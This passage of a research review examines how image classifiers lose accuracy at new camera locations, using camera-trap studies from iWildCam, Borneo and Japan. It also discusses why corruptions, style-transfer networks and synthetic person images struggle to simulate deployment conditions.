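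| Simulated light and noise | Zeng and colleagues | Rank-1 from 88.8% to 0.4%, or to 66.2% after training on altered images | Partly: the same photographs, but light and noise change together |
| Rain, snow and fog | Xu and Zhu; Zhao and colleagues | No separate figure | No |

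## How much accuracy do camera-trap classifiers lose at new locations?

In three studies from 2018 to 2020, species classifiers made at least twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones, and in two of the studies more than seven times as many. Better networks and tighter image crops have since reduced the accuracy loss, but unevenly. In a 2026 test in Japan, four models were 59% to 98% accurate in regions missing from their training data, and all four did worst in the same region.

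Tests of camera-trap classifiers at new locations usually have fewer confounding differences than cross-dataset tests in re-ID. A camera trap stays in one place, so researchers can hold out whole cameras from a single project for testing and keep the organisation, equipment and list of species much the same.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery and colleagues used pictures from 20 camera traps in the southwestern United States. They trained models on a handful of the locations, then tested them on new pictures from those locations and on pictures from the others. The classification error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Detectors also did worse at new locations, but their performance dropped less than the classifiers' did.

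Detection probably transfers better because the detector only has to distinguish animals from scenery. A dark, blurred shape may be recognizable as an animal but not as a boar, and a system that mistakes the boar for a deer has still detected it. A new mix of species therefore affects detection less than classification.

Later studies suggest that general-purpose detectors do fairly well at new locations. In SatoyamaCT, a Japanese dataset by Inoshita and colleagues, MegaDetector drew 12,642 boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, and experts found that only 349 of them (3%) contained no animal. That figure doesn't count the animals MegaDetector missed, and it depends on the confidence threshold and the number of empty frames. Fergus's system, with a lower threshold of 0.25, labelled 30% of empty frames as animals.

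*Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (Norman, Bischoff and colleagues, 2023) lists two more classifiers that were very accurate at familiar locations but much less accurate elsewhere. The accuracy of a model by Schneider and colleagues (2020) fell from 95.6% at familiar locations to 68.7% at new ones in the same dataset. The accuracy of a model by Tabak and colleagues (2019) fell from 97.6% to 82% on a different dataset.

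*WildIng* (2026) pairs the Terra Incognita images with Snapshot Serengeti, a collection from the African savanna, to study the shift between continents. This shift is much larger than the shift between neighbouring cameras because few species live in both places.

### iWildCam and its WILDS version

Twenty cameras are a small sample, and the iWildCam competitions used hundreds. Every edition from 2018 to 2021 put the training and test cameras at different locations. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes 203,314 training images from 323 locations and 60,214 test images from 91 others. The images come from 12 countries and show 206 species, and about half of them are empty.

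The WILDS benchmark uses a version of the 2020 data with 203,029 images from 323 cameras and 182 species. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives the sizes of its main parts, and Koh and colleagues report the scores of a conventionally trained network:

| Part of the data | Cameras | Images | Baseline macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 | |
| Test at familiar cameras | The same 243 | 8,154 | 0.47 |
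| Test at new cameras | 48 others | 42,791 | 0.31 |

The remaining 32 cameras provide a validation set for choosing settings before the final test. The network's score was 0.16 lower at the new cameras than at the familiar ones, a drop of a third.

Koh and colleagues explain that part of a gap like this may come from harder images and not from the shift. Darkness raises the same problem in re-ID. Separating the two effects requires a model trained on many labelled images from the test cameras. For iWildCam, they relied on the random assignment of cameras to the two groups, which should make the groups about equally difficult.

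That assumption is reasonable, but 48 cameras is a small sample when each photographs only some of the 182 species. Macro-F1 also averages only over the species that appear in a test set, so the two scores can cover different species. The test set for familiar cameras averages fewer than 45 images per listed species, which is few for a stable macro-F1. The 0.16 difference is therefore good evidence of a large loss, but only a rough estimate of its size.

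Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, found two other problems with the dataset. Scores on the validation cameras predicted scores on the test cameras only weakly, so the best model on one group of new cameras may not be the best on another. An operator who tests several classifiers at a few new sites would face the same difficulty. Certain cameras are also strongly correlated with certain labels, so a network can learn backgrounds as shortcuts.

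The WILDS benchmark probably understates the accuracy loss in a new region. It splits the data by camera, not by country, so a test camera may be in the same reserve as several training cameras.

### How far scores have risen

Of three training methods designed for this kind of shift, only CORAL improved on conventional training, and the gain was small. Koh and colleagues measured a macro-F1 at new cameras of 0.31 with conventional training, 0.33 with CORAL, 0.24 with Group DRO and 0.15 with IRM.

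Larger pretrained networks helped more. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists a top score of 0.46 for new cameras in its table *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*. That score came from FLYP, a December 2022 method for fine-tuning a large pretrained vision transformer. A similar transformer with conventional training scored 0.41. For familiar cameras, the top score in Wizwand's *Wildlife Species Classification on WILDS-iWildCam ID (test)* is 0.60, also from December 2022 and apparently also from FLYP.

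| Model | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Koh and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| FLYP (2022) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

FLYP does almost as well at new cameras as the baseline did at familiar ones, which helps operators. But the gap between familiar and new cameras hardly shrank, because FLYP improved on the baseline at both. This fits the main finding of *Accuracy on the Line*, that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are strongly correlated.

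These figures are not a reliable guide to the state of the art in 2026, because Wizwand's table for new cameras has no entry after August 2023 and its best score predates models such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. The site also contains errors or mixes results from different tests. One overview lists a top "accuracy" of 52.5% for familiar iWildCam cameras and 72.7% for new ones, which makes no sense if both figures measure the same thing. The same overview lists a slightly higher top macro-F1 of 0.464 in another iWildCam table.

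Papers that name the same benchmark may not use the same data. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes WILDS-iWildCam as having about 201,000 training images from 323 locations and 60,000 test images from 91 others. Those numbers resemble those of the 2021 competition, not those of the WILDS split. Checking the number of test cameras can help show whether a new score is comparable with the 0.31 baseline.

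### New cameras and new habitats in Borneo

Norman and colleagues asked whether a change of habitat adds to the accuracy lost from a change of camera. They used images from the SAFE Project in Malaysian Borneo, taken between 2011 and 2018 at sites affected to different degrees by logging. Their disturbance scale has five levels: undisturbed forest, disturbed forest, heavily disturbed forest, herbaceous scrub and open ground. Removing empty and unusable images left 378,000 from 640 camera deployments.

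They split the pictures in two ways. The first kept each burst of ten pictures together but let the same camera supply both training and test bursts. The second held back 10% of the cameras at each level of disturbance. Each version of the dataset had 14 animal classes. They trained Inceptionv3 on every combination of levels and kept the total number of training images constant within each version.

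The table gives mean F1 for whole images. The scores for familiar cameras come from the first way of dividing the data and the rest from the second:

| Disturbance levels in training | Familiar cameras, familiar level | New cameras, familiar level | New cameras, new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

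The change of camera caused most of the loss. With one level in training, F1 fell by 0.45 on new cameras in a familiar type of habitat, and by only another 0.05 when the habitat was also new. The 0.45 drop is less certain, because the two versions of the dataset contain different images and perhaps different species, but it is nine times as large as the other.

In their first test, Norman and colleagues divided the data by burst, and F1 was 0.76 at the level of disturbance used in training and 0.30 at the others. This drop may not be due to habitat, because every picture from another level also came from another camera, and the later test shows that new cameras alone can cause a loss of about that size.

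More varied training data helped, as it did in re-ID. At new cameras in a new habitat, F1 rose from 0.27 with one level in training to 0.41 with four, using the same number of images. But adding levels also adds cameras, so the benefit may come from more varied cameras rather than more varied forest. Comparing models trained on one level and on several, with the same number of cameras, would separate the two effects.

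Cropping helped even more. Norman and colleagues ran MegaDetector on the images, cut out the highest-confidence box in each and trained the network again on these crops. With all five levels in training, F1 at new cameras was 0.77 for crops and 0.47 for whole images. F1 for crops from familiar cameras was 0.87, so changing cameras lowered it by about 0.10, far less than with whole images. Habitat still had some effect. At new cameras in an unfamiliar habitat, F1 was 0.62 when the network was trained on crops from one level and 0.73 when it was trained on crops from four.

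Those scores exclude the animals that MegaDetector missed, often because only a leg or a tail was in the picture. When Norman and colleagues counted such images as errors, the crop classifier's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. The whole-image classifier lost only 1 point on the same images because it could still try to name the animals. The benefit of cropping clearly outweighed this loss in Borneo, but a project studying a rare animal that often appears at the edge of the frame should check how many the detector misses. The classifier also has to receive the kind of image it trained on, since F1 dropped sharply when Norman and colleagues trained on crops and tested on whole images.

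An ecologist who uses someone else's classifier faces a larger change than those in these tests, because the equipment and species list may also differ. Inoshita and colleagues cite Vélez and colleagues' (2023) comparison of camera-trap platforms as part of their evidence that shifts between locations are an unavoidable practical problem. Fergus's British test, which is similar in kind, gave a macro-F1 of 0.84. This is far above the WILDS scores, but the test covers only 14 species, and some of the cameras may not have been new to the model.

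### SatoyamaCT: three regions of Japan

Inoshita and colleagues published the most detailed recent test. They wanted to know whether a classifier could monitor the deer, boar and macaques that damage Japanese farms and forests. Their cropped images divide up as follows:

| Region | Format | Crops | Most common species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mie | Photographs | 4,736 | Raccoon dog |
| Wakayama | Video | 5,454 | Sika deer, wild boar |
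| Shizuoka | Video | 2,452 | Sika deer, Japanese macaque |

About 76% of the crops are monochrome infrared images taken at night. For video, the researchers took five frames from each clip. The main tests use the five species with enough images: sika deer (5,724 crops), raccoon dog (3,145), wild boar (1,113), Japanese macaque (982) and Japanese hare (465).

Ecologists confirmed every label. As a check, a second expert independently labelled 1,000 of the video crops. The two experts agreed on 77.7% of these when "unknown" and "no animal" counted as possible answers, and on 94.8% of the crops where both named a species. Agreement beyond chance was about the same in Wakayama as in Shizuoka, so careless labelling in Wakayama is unlikely to explain the results there.

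In the main test, Inoshita and colleagues trained on two regions and tested on the third. For their reference model, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of BioCLIP, a foundation model for recognising species, and left BioCLIP itself unchanged. They repeated the test with three other models. One was the same kind of classifier trained on DINOv2 embeddings. The other two were BioCLIP and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, both fully fine-tuned, which means that training adjusted the whole network.

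| Model | Mie | Wakayama | Shizuoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, linear classifier | 0.839 | 0.593 | 0.816 |
| DINOv2, linear classifier | 0.975 | 0.803 | 0.955 |
| ImageNet transformer, fine-tuned | 0.884 | 0.725 | 0.957 |
| BioCLIP, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.628 | 0.934 |

All four models were least accurate in Wakayama, scoring 16 to 27 percentage points below the mean of the other two regions. The reference model's 95% interval in Wakayama, 0.58 to 0.61, is far from its intervals for the other regions. This interval accounts only for chance variation in which images were in the test set. A model's accuracy in a fourth region is much less certain, because the study has only three.

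### Does the gap lie in the data or in the model?

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the gap is inherent in the data, because better embeddings and training methods did not remove it. They are right that Wakayama was always the hardest region, but how hard it was varied greatly with the choice of model.

Switching from BioCLIP to DINOv2 cut the error in Wakayama by about half, from 41% to 20%. This brought accuracy there to 0.803, close to what BioCLIP achieved in the easier regions. The gap between regions shrank from 23 to 16 points, but the ratio between their error rates grew because errors elsewhere fell proportionally more, to between 2% and 5%. An operator in Wakayama would care most about the drop in local error.

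A second set of tests, within Wakayama, helps to separate the difficulty of the images from the loss due to the shift. The cameras there stood at several positions, such as the upper, middle and lower parts of a broadleaf wood, a conifer stand and a field. Inoshita and colleagues held out one position at a time. Accuracy for the five main positions was as follows:

| Position held out | BioCLIP, linear classifier | ImageNet transformer, fine-tuned |
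|---|---|---|
| Broadleaf, upper | 0.661 | 0.866 |
| Broadleaf, middle | 0.633 | 0.927 |
| Broadleaf, lower | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Conifer | 0.575 | 0.784 |
| Field | 0.472 | 0.907 |
| Mean of the five | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| All of Wakayama held out | 0.593 | 0.725 |

Two more positions have few images or species, and the table omits them.

The BioCLIP classifier scored no higher in Wakayama when trained on other cameras there than when trained in Mie and Shizuoka, so its low score in Wakayama is weak evidence of distribution shift. The more likely cause is that BioCLIP's frozen embeddings do not separate the species well in these images, which a linear classifier cannot correct.

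The fine-tuned transformer lost accuracy because of the shift. Its accuracy at new positions in Wakayama averaged 0.87 when it had trained elsewhere in Wakayama, and 0.725 when it had trained only in other regions. The test images were largely the same in both cases, so about 14 points of accuracy depended on having local pictures in training. This estimate is rough because the mean ignores the different numbers of images at each position, and most of the fine-tuning results come from a single run. A well-trained network could classify most Wakayama images correctly, so the images themselves are not the main obstacle.

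Fine-tuning also removed much of the loss between positions. Accuracy in the field, the hardest position for the BioCLIP classifier, rose from 0.472 to 0.907. Some of the apparent failure to generalise came from a shortage of good labels. After experts reviewed 1,863 image crops that they had first marked as uncertain, the fine-tuned model's macro-F1 range across positions rose from 0.38–0.79 to 0.53–0.88.

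Training methods designed for distribution shift did not fix the lower performance in Wakayama. With BioCLIP's embeddings, GroupDRO reduced the gap in macro-F1 between Wakayama and the other regions from 0.143 to 0.085, but mainly because macro-F1 in Mie fell from 0.536 to 0.430. In Wakayama it rose only from 0.371 to 0.375. CORAL and DANN lowered macro-F1 in all three regions. With the fine-tuned transformer, accuracy in Wakayama was 0.710 with GroupDRO, 0.728 with SWAD, which averages the network's weights over the course of training, and 0.724 with conventional training.

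These results don't show which difference between the regions causes the loss. Mie supplied photographs and the other two regions video, so Inoshita and colleagues repeated the test with video alone. When trained only on Shizuoka video, the fine-tuned transformer scored 0.722 in Wakayama, almost the same as the 0.725 it reached with the Mie photographs added. It scored 0.935 in Shizuoka when trained only on Wakayama video. The difference between photographs and video is therefore not the main cause of the gap.

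The video test is also imbalanced, since the model for Wakayama had at most 2,452 training crops and the model for Shizuoka had up to 5,454. Adding thousands of photographs from Mie barely helped, so the number of images is probably not decisive, but their content may be.

The mix of species is a more likely cause. Boar are among the most common animals in Wakayama but not in the other regions, so holding out Wakayama probably removes most boar images from the training set and leaves the model few examples to learn from. Inoshita and colleagues show images of boar, hares and raccoon dogs that the BioCLIP classifier labelled as deer with 97% to 99% confidence, which fits this explanation.

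Correcting for the local frequencies of species would not be enough to repair such errors. If a classifier gives deer 97% and boar 3%, the correction would change its answer only if the ratio of boar to deer were more than about 32 times as high in Wakayama as in the training data. Adding boar images from somewhere else to the training data would be a better test. If accuracy in Wakayama then rose sharply, the shortage of boar images caused the errors. Otherwise, the cameras and landscape would be the most likely causes.

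### From daylight to infrared

Most animals in SatoyamaCT appear in infrared, where they have no colour and their eyes and fur reflect light differently. To measure the effect of this change without a change of species, Inoshita and colleagues looked only at sika deer. They report recall, the share of deer images that the model labelled as deer:

| Training images | Test images | Recall for deer |
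|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Infrared | 0.63 |
| Infrared | Daylight | 0.75 |

A model trained on daytime images missed 37% of the deer at night, and one trained on night images missed 25% by day. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that moving from colour to infrared is harder than the reverse. This is plausible, because only a model trained on colour images can come to depend on colour. But the daytime model may have done worse because it had fewer examples, as the dataset has about three times as many infrared crops as daytime ones.

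These figures also do not separate the effect of the shift from that of the images' difficulty. Separating the two would require measuring the recall of a model trained and tested under the same kind of light.

Norman and colleagues mixed day and night images because earlier studies had found that this made little difference. The two findings are compatible if a network can learn both kinds of image when trained on both. An operator should therefore include plenty of each in the training data, particularly for species active at all hours.

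### Confidence in a new region

A wrong label does less harm if the model assigns it low confidence, because a person can then check the image. This requires good calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. To calculate it, researchers group predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

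A common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling. A classifier gives each class i a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose the T that gives the best match on labelled images they already have.

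With the BioCLIP classifier, this worked in two regions and backfired in the third:

| Region held out | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Mie | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| Shizuoka | 0.069 | 0.031 |
| Wakayama | 0.088 | 0.147 |

A single temperature T cannot correct underconfidence in one region and overconfidence in another. Suppose a model's average confidence is 75% everywhere, but it is right 82% of the time in one region and 59% of the time in another. A T that raises average confidence to 80% reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 7 points to 2 in the first region but increases it from 16 to 21 in the second. Something like this probably happened in Wakayama, where the model would have been wrong on four images in ten and its confidence scores would have been even less accurate after a standard correction.

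Confidence can still be useful for ranking images, even when the percentages are wrong. In selective prediction, the model labels only the images it is most confident about and leaves the rest to a person. The table gives the accuracy of the BioCLIP classifier on the images it labels:

| Share of images the model labels | Mie | Wakayama | Shizuoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.839 | 0.593 | 0.816 |
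| 90% | 0.885 | 0.629 | 0.869 |
| 70% | 0.948 | 0.717 | 0.951 |
| 50% | 0.987 | 0.815 | 0.986 |

In Wakayama, accuracy rose to 81.5% when the model labelled only the half of the images it was most confident about. It would have been right on about 37% of the other half, so its confidence separated easier images from harder ones.

Expert review of uncertain images seems a less practical answer to the regional gap than Inoshita and colleagues suggest. Of 1,000 images from Wakayama, experts would have to label 500, and the model would still mislabel about 93 of the rest, compared with about 7 in Mie or Shizuoka. The review would also miss some of the remaining Wakayama errors because the model makes them with high confidence, such as when it labels boar as deer at 97% or more.

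Using a better model helps nearly as much as selective prediction, without the extra work. DINOv2 had an accuracy of 0.803 on all the Wakayama images, almost the same as BioCLIP on the half it was most confident about. DINOv2 with selective prediction would presumably do better still, but Inoshita and colleagues report selective prediction only for BioCLIP.

### Animals that are not on the list

A new region may also have species that the classifier wasn't trained on. Inoshita and colleagues trained a model on the five common species and tested whether it could flag the rarer animals as unfamiliar. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of an unfamiliar species gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen image of a known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

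The best method reached 0.955 over the whole dataset. It ran the fine-tuned transformer several times on each image with parts of the network randomly switched off, then measured how uncertain the combined predictions were. A simpler method, which treats low confidence in the top class as a sign of novelty, reached 0.825 with the BioCLIP classifier.

With the simpler method, AUROC varied widely by region. It was 0.964 in Mie, 0.844 in Shizuoka and 0.663 in Wakayama, so the model's confidence would give an operator in Wakayama little warning of an unfamiliar species. The best method might do better there, but there are no regional figures for it.

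Distribution shift does not explain the low figure in Wakayama, because the known species in the training and test sets came from the same regions, with separate video clips in each. The model did badly despite training on local images, and so did the BioCLIP classifier when the researchers held out single positions. Both results suggest that an operator should compare several models on a small set of labelled local images before attributing poor accuracy to the new location.

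## Why is it hard to model these changes before deployment?

Developers could try to imitate the conditions of a new city or forest in advance, for instance by darkening pictures, adding fog or generating images of people in other clothes. This is hard because the conditions combine in too many ways, datasets cover few places, several conditions usually change together, and some go unnoticed until a model fails. Researchers have tried using lists of image filters, networks that learn to restyle pictures, and generated images of people. All three help with conditions that somebody has thought of or already photographed, but none can replace a test on images from the new place.

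### Too many combinations

Suppose eight factors determine what a picture looks like: light, weather, season, camera height, image quality, background, clothing and pose. If each has four levels, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. The 32,668 images in Market-1501 would cover just under half of them, even if no two images showed the same combination. Twenty images of each combination would require about 1.3 million images, and a ninth factor with four levels would quadruple that.

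A test does not always need every combination. If each factor changed accuracy by a fixed amount regardless of the others, 25 conditions would be enough (one baseline and three changes for each of the eight factors). If factors interacted only in pairs, the test would have to cover 448 pairs of levels, since each factor has four levels. Each picture contains 28 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen combinations could include them all.

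Nobody knows beforehand which interactions between factors matter. Testing every pair of factors would show that coat colour stops helping to identify people after dark, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when a person in a dark coat walks under a high camera at night.

### Many images, few places

Market-1501 has over 30,000 images but only six cameras, so it samples "place" six times. The effect on a test is easy to calculate. If a test has C cameras and N images, the variance of its average accuracy is roughly

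s_camera² / C + s_image² / N

where s_camera is the standard deviation of accuracy between cameras and s_image is the standard deviation of results within a camera. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on average, and its accuracy varies between cameras with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With six cameras and 30,000 images, the choice of cameras contributes a standard error of 4.1 points and the choice of images only 0.2. Doubling the number of images would barely help, while doubling the number of cameras would reduce the 4.1 points to 2.9.

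Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the cameras are a random sample of all the places that matter, and six cameras outside one supermarket are not. Having so few places also limits training. If one place in ten has some feature, such as wet cobbles that reflect the street lamps, there is a 53% chance that six randomly chosen places will all lack it.

Larger datasets do not necessarily cover many more places or seasons. MSMT17, described in *Person Transfer GAN to Bridge Domain Gap for Person Re-Identification* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), has 126,441 images, but they all come from 15 cameras on one campus. The footage consists of three hours of video from each of four days, chosen for their different weather within a single month, so it can't be used to compare summer with winter. Camera-trap collections cover more places. The WILDS version of iWildCam, for example,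 has 243 training cameras.

### Conditions that change together

Winter brings snow, coats and low light at the same time. Suppose a re-ID system succeeds in 80% of searches in July and 50% in January. If every coat in the images appears in low light and every T-shirt in sunshine, we can't tell from the images how much of the 30-point drop comes from the coats. We would need exceptions, such as images of people in coats on a bright, cold day, and a dataset may have few of them.

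This bundling reduces the number of combinations a developer has to consider, because hardly anyone wears a T-shirt in the snow. But the bundles differ between places. In a warm city, December evenings are dark, but there is no snow and few people wear heavy coats. If a model's training images show darkness only together with coats, it has not been trained on that combination. A simulator that varies each factor independently avoids this gap, but many of the scenes it generates never occur in reality.

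### Conditions nobody thought of

A developer can simulate a condition only after somebody has recognised that it matters. The standard re-ID datasets gave developers little reason to test on women in hijabs and long coats. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues then collected such images and found that accuracy fell even further on them than it does when a model trained on one of the older datasets is tested on another.

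Some shifts have no obvious cause, even after researchers have measured them. Researchers built ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet, by reproducing the original collection procedure. According to Taori and colleagues, people classify the two sets about equally well, but networks do worse on the new one. Even an unusually robust model, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 percentage points, compared with the 8.6 predicted from its accuracy on the original set. The two sets have no obvious difference, such as fog or darkness, that a developer could simulate.

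### A fixed list of corruptions

The simplest way to model variation is to write down a list of changes and program each one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this for ImageNet. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
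| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 simulated corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 conditions. Some also vary at random within a level. The fog program, for example, generates a different cloud for every image.

Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an older network. For a corruption c, they add up the model's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

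CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(model) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean of the 15 values, usually multiplied by 100. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made only 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so its advantage was smaller on corrupted images. The advantage also varied with the type of corruption, with a CE of 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted glass.

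Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the listed corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model performs on unfamiliar ones. Earlier work they cite found that training on one kind of blur did not generalize to other kinds. A developer who trains on the whole list will get a better score, but the score will be less useful for predicting how the model handles the next unexpected change.

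The list also has gaps. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no corruptions that hide part of the object, shift it or rotate it, though Hendrycks and Dietterich cover small shifts and rotations in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. Chen, Wang and Zheng added rain, which was also missing, in *Benchmarks for Corruption Invariant Person Re-identification* (2021).

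Rain would be easy to add to ImageNet-C's list of corruptions, but other omissions are harder to fix. Each corruption is a filter applied to a finished image, so it cannot change the camera's height or put a person in a winter coat. ImageNet-C also applies only one corruption at a time, whereas a real camera at dusk may produce an image that is dark, noisy and blurred. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the world, but the benchmark's mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruptions equally. The real frequencies also differ from site to site.

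An average score can also hide differences between models. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested seven levels of contrast and found that the models' ranking changed with the level. An operator at a site with slight haze might choose the wrong model from an average score that includes results from thick fog.

### Networks that learn to restyle pictures

A developer can train a network to copy the look of a new place from examples instead of programming it. Wei and colleagues used this approach to make labelled pictures from one re-ID dataset look as if another dataset's cameras had taken them. Their Person Transfer GAN builds on CycleGAN, which learns from two image collections that need not show the same people.

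One generator network converts pictures from the style of A to the style of B, and another converts them back. For each style, a discriminator network learns to distinguish converted pictures from real ones, which pushes the generators to produce convincing images. Training also penalizes the generators when a picture converted to the other style and back doesn't match the original.

CycleGAN might change the person so much that the identity label becomes wrong. Wei and colleagues therefore added an identity loss. For pictures from A it is

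E[ ‖(G(a) − a) ⊙ M(a)‖ ]

where a is a picture, G(a) is its converted version, and M(a) is a mask that equals 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere. The loss for pictures from B has the same form. It lets the background change freely but penalises any change to the person. This protects the label, but it also discourages the network from simulating new clothes, or even a large change in the light on the person.

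Wei and colleagues trained a GoogLeNet network on the original and on the converted images. Its rank-1 scores were as follows:

| Labelled images from | Tested on | Original images | Converted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK03 | PRID-2011 | 2.0% | 37.5% |
| Market-1501 | PRID-2011 | 5.0% | 33.5% |
| DukeMTMC-reID | MSMT17 | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| Market-1501 | MSMT17 | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| CUHK03 | MSMT17 | 2.8% | 6.5% |

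The gains on PRID-2011 are large, but that dataset has only two cameras, and Wei and colleagues trained a separate translator for each. When they converted the CUHK03 images to the style of only one camera, rank-1 accuracy was about 18%. For MSMT17 they used one translator for all 15 cameras, which they acknowledge is not the best method. The MSMT17 search is also harder because its test includes 3,060 people, compared with 200 for PRID-2011. On MSMT17, 16,522 converted Duke images were about as useful as 2,602 labelled images from the dataset, a ratio of roughly six to one.

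The method needs images from the new site, though not labels, so an operator can use it only once the cameras are running, which is too late for a forecast. *Minimizing the Pretraining Gap* (2025) replaces CycleGAN with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, but still fine-tunes it on images from the target dataset.

### Learning a condition instead of a place

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, ask for less. Their translator needs pictures of a condition, such as snow, and these can come from somewhere else. It learns a function G(x, δ) from unlabelled pictures with and without snow, which need not show the same scenes. Here x is a picture and δ is a set of eight numbers that control how the snow looks. The classifier, with weights w, then trains on the hardest versions of each picture:

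min over w of the average of [ max over δ of loss(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

Finding the true maximum would be too slow, so one version of the method tries a fixed number of random settings of δ, such as ten, for each batch of images and trains on the settings with the highest loss, along with the original images.

Robey and colleagues tested this version on pictures of traffic signs with six levels of each condition, from 0 (none) to 5 (the most severe). The translator learned from levels 0 and 2. The table gives accuracy at level 5, which neither the translator nor the classifiers had encountered:

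| Condition | Standard training | Training with the translator |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 74.8% |

The comparison gives standard training an advantage, because it used labelled images from level 2 while the new method used only unlabelled ones. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn from mild snow to cope with heavier snow.

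Translators can also reduce two of the four obstacles. For combinations, Robey and colleagues trained two translators separately and ran one after the other. This raised accuracy on images with both low contrast and fog from 8.4% to 23.2%, although neither the translators nor the classifier had trained on such images. For the shortage of places, they trained a snow translator on ImageNet pictures and used it to train a traffic sign classifier, whose accuracy in snow rose from 52.0% to 62.2%.

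However, a classifier that is right 23% of the time is still useless in practice. Much of the variation in these tests is also artificial. The snow and fog in the ImageNet experiments come from ImageNet-C, which generates them with software, so the translator learned to imitate a filter. Real snowfall is harder to copy because it also changes what people wear, leaves footprints and wets the lens. The method also requires pictures of the condition, so it can't help with a condition that nobody has noticed.

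### Generated people and scenes

A generator can produce training images without filming anyone. *Synthetic-to-Real Text-Based Person Anomaly Search via Multi-Model Retrieval Fusion and Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026) describes a related idea, domain randomisation, which varies simulated scenes widely so that models transfer better to real ones. The hope is that images from a real city will then fall within the range of variation the model saw in training.

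*A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* introduces GenePerson, a synthetic dataset of 130,519 images of 6,641 people. ChatGPT supplies lists of colours, patterns, clothing styles, body shapes, hairstyles and skin colours, and a program combines entries from these lists into descriptions. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, then draws each character in several poses, and the program pastes the figures onto generated backgrounds, such as streets and parks, in daylight, at dusk or at night.

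The table shows how well models did on Market-1501 without training on it:

| Training images | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC-reID (real) | 49.8% | 0.225 |
| UnrealPerson (game engine) | 54.4% | 0.279 |
| RandPerson (game engine) | 55.6% | 0.288 |
| GenePerson | 57.0% | 0.319 |
| GenePerson, with the paper's own training method | 57.7% | 0.326 |

The paper's text gives the 57.0% as mAP, but its results table lists that figure as the rank-1 score and 0.319 as the mAP. The 56.1% on DukeMTMC-reID is also a rank-1 score, with an mAP of 0.361. Training on generated people worked better than training on real people from one other campus, but the mAP of 0.319 is only about a third of the 0.93 that a recent model reached after training on Market-1501 itself.

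Generation is the best of the three approaches at separating conditions that usually occur together, since a program can show the same character in sunshine and at night. But the program can vary only the attributes that its makers included in the descriptions. GenePerson also encourages models to use clothing as a shortcut for identifying people, because its makers removed duplicate combinations of top, trousers and shoes.

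Lee and colleagues note that earlier synthetic datasets also had few character models, simple surroundings and a limited range of poses and clothes. *OmniPerson* (2025) reports that generators also produce identity drift, in which the person changes from one image to the next. Images with the same label then show different people, so the labels are wrong.

Mixing synthetic and real images may avoid some of these problems. *CNS-Bench* fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts synthetic and ImageNet images. Accuracy improved on a real dataset with a distribution shift and did not fall significantly on ImageNet.

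### Do corruptions predict performance in new places?

Even an unrealistic simulation would be useful if the models that did best on it also did best in new places. Two large studies reached different conclusions about whether this is true of synthetic corruptions.

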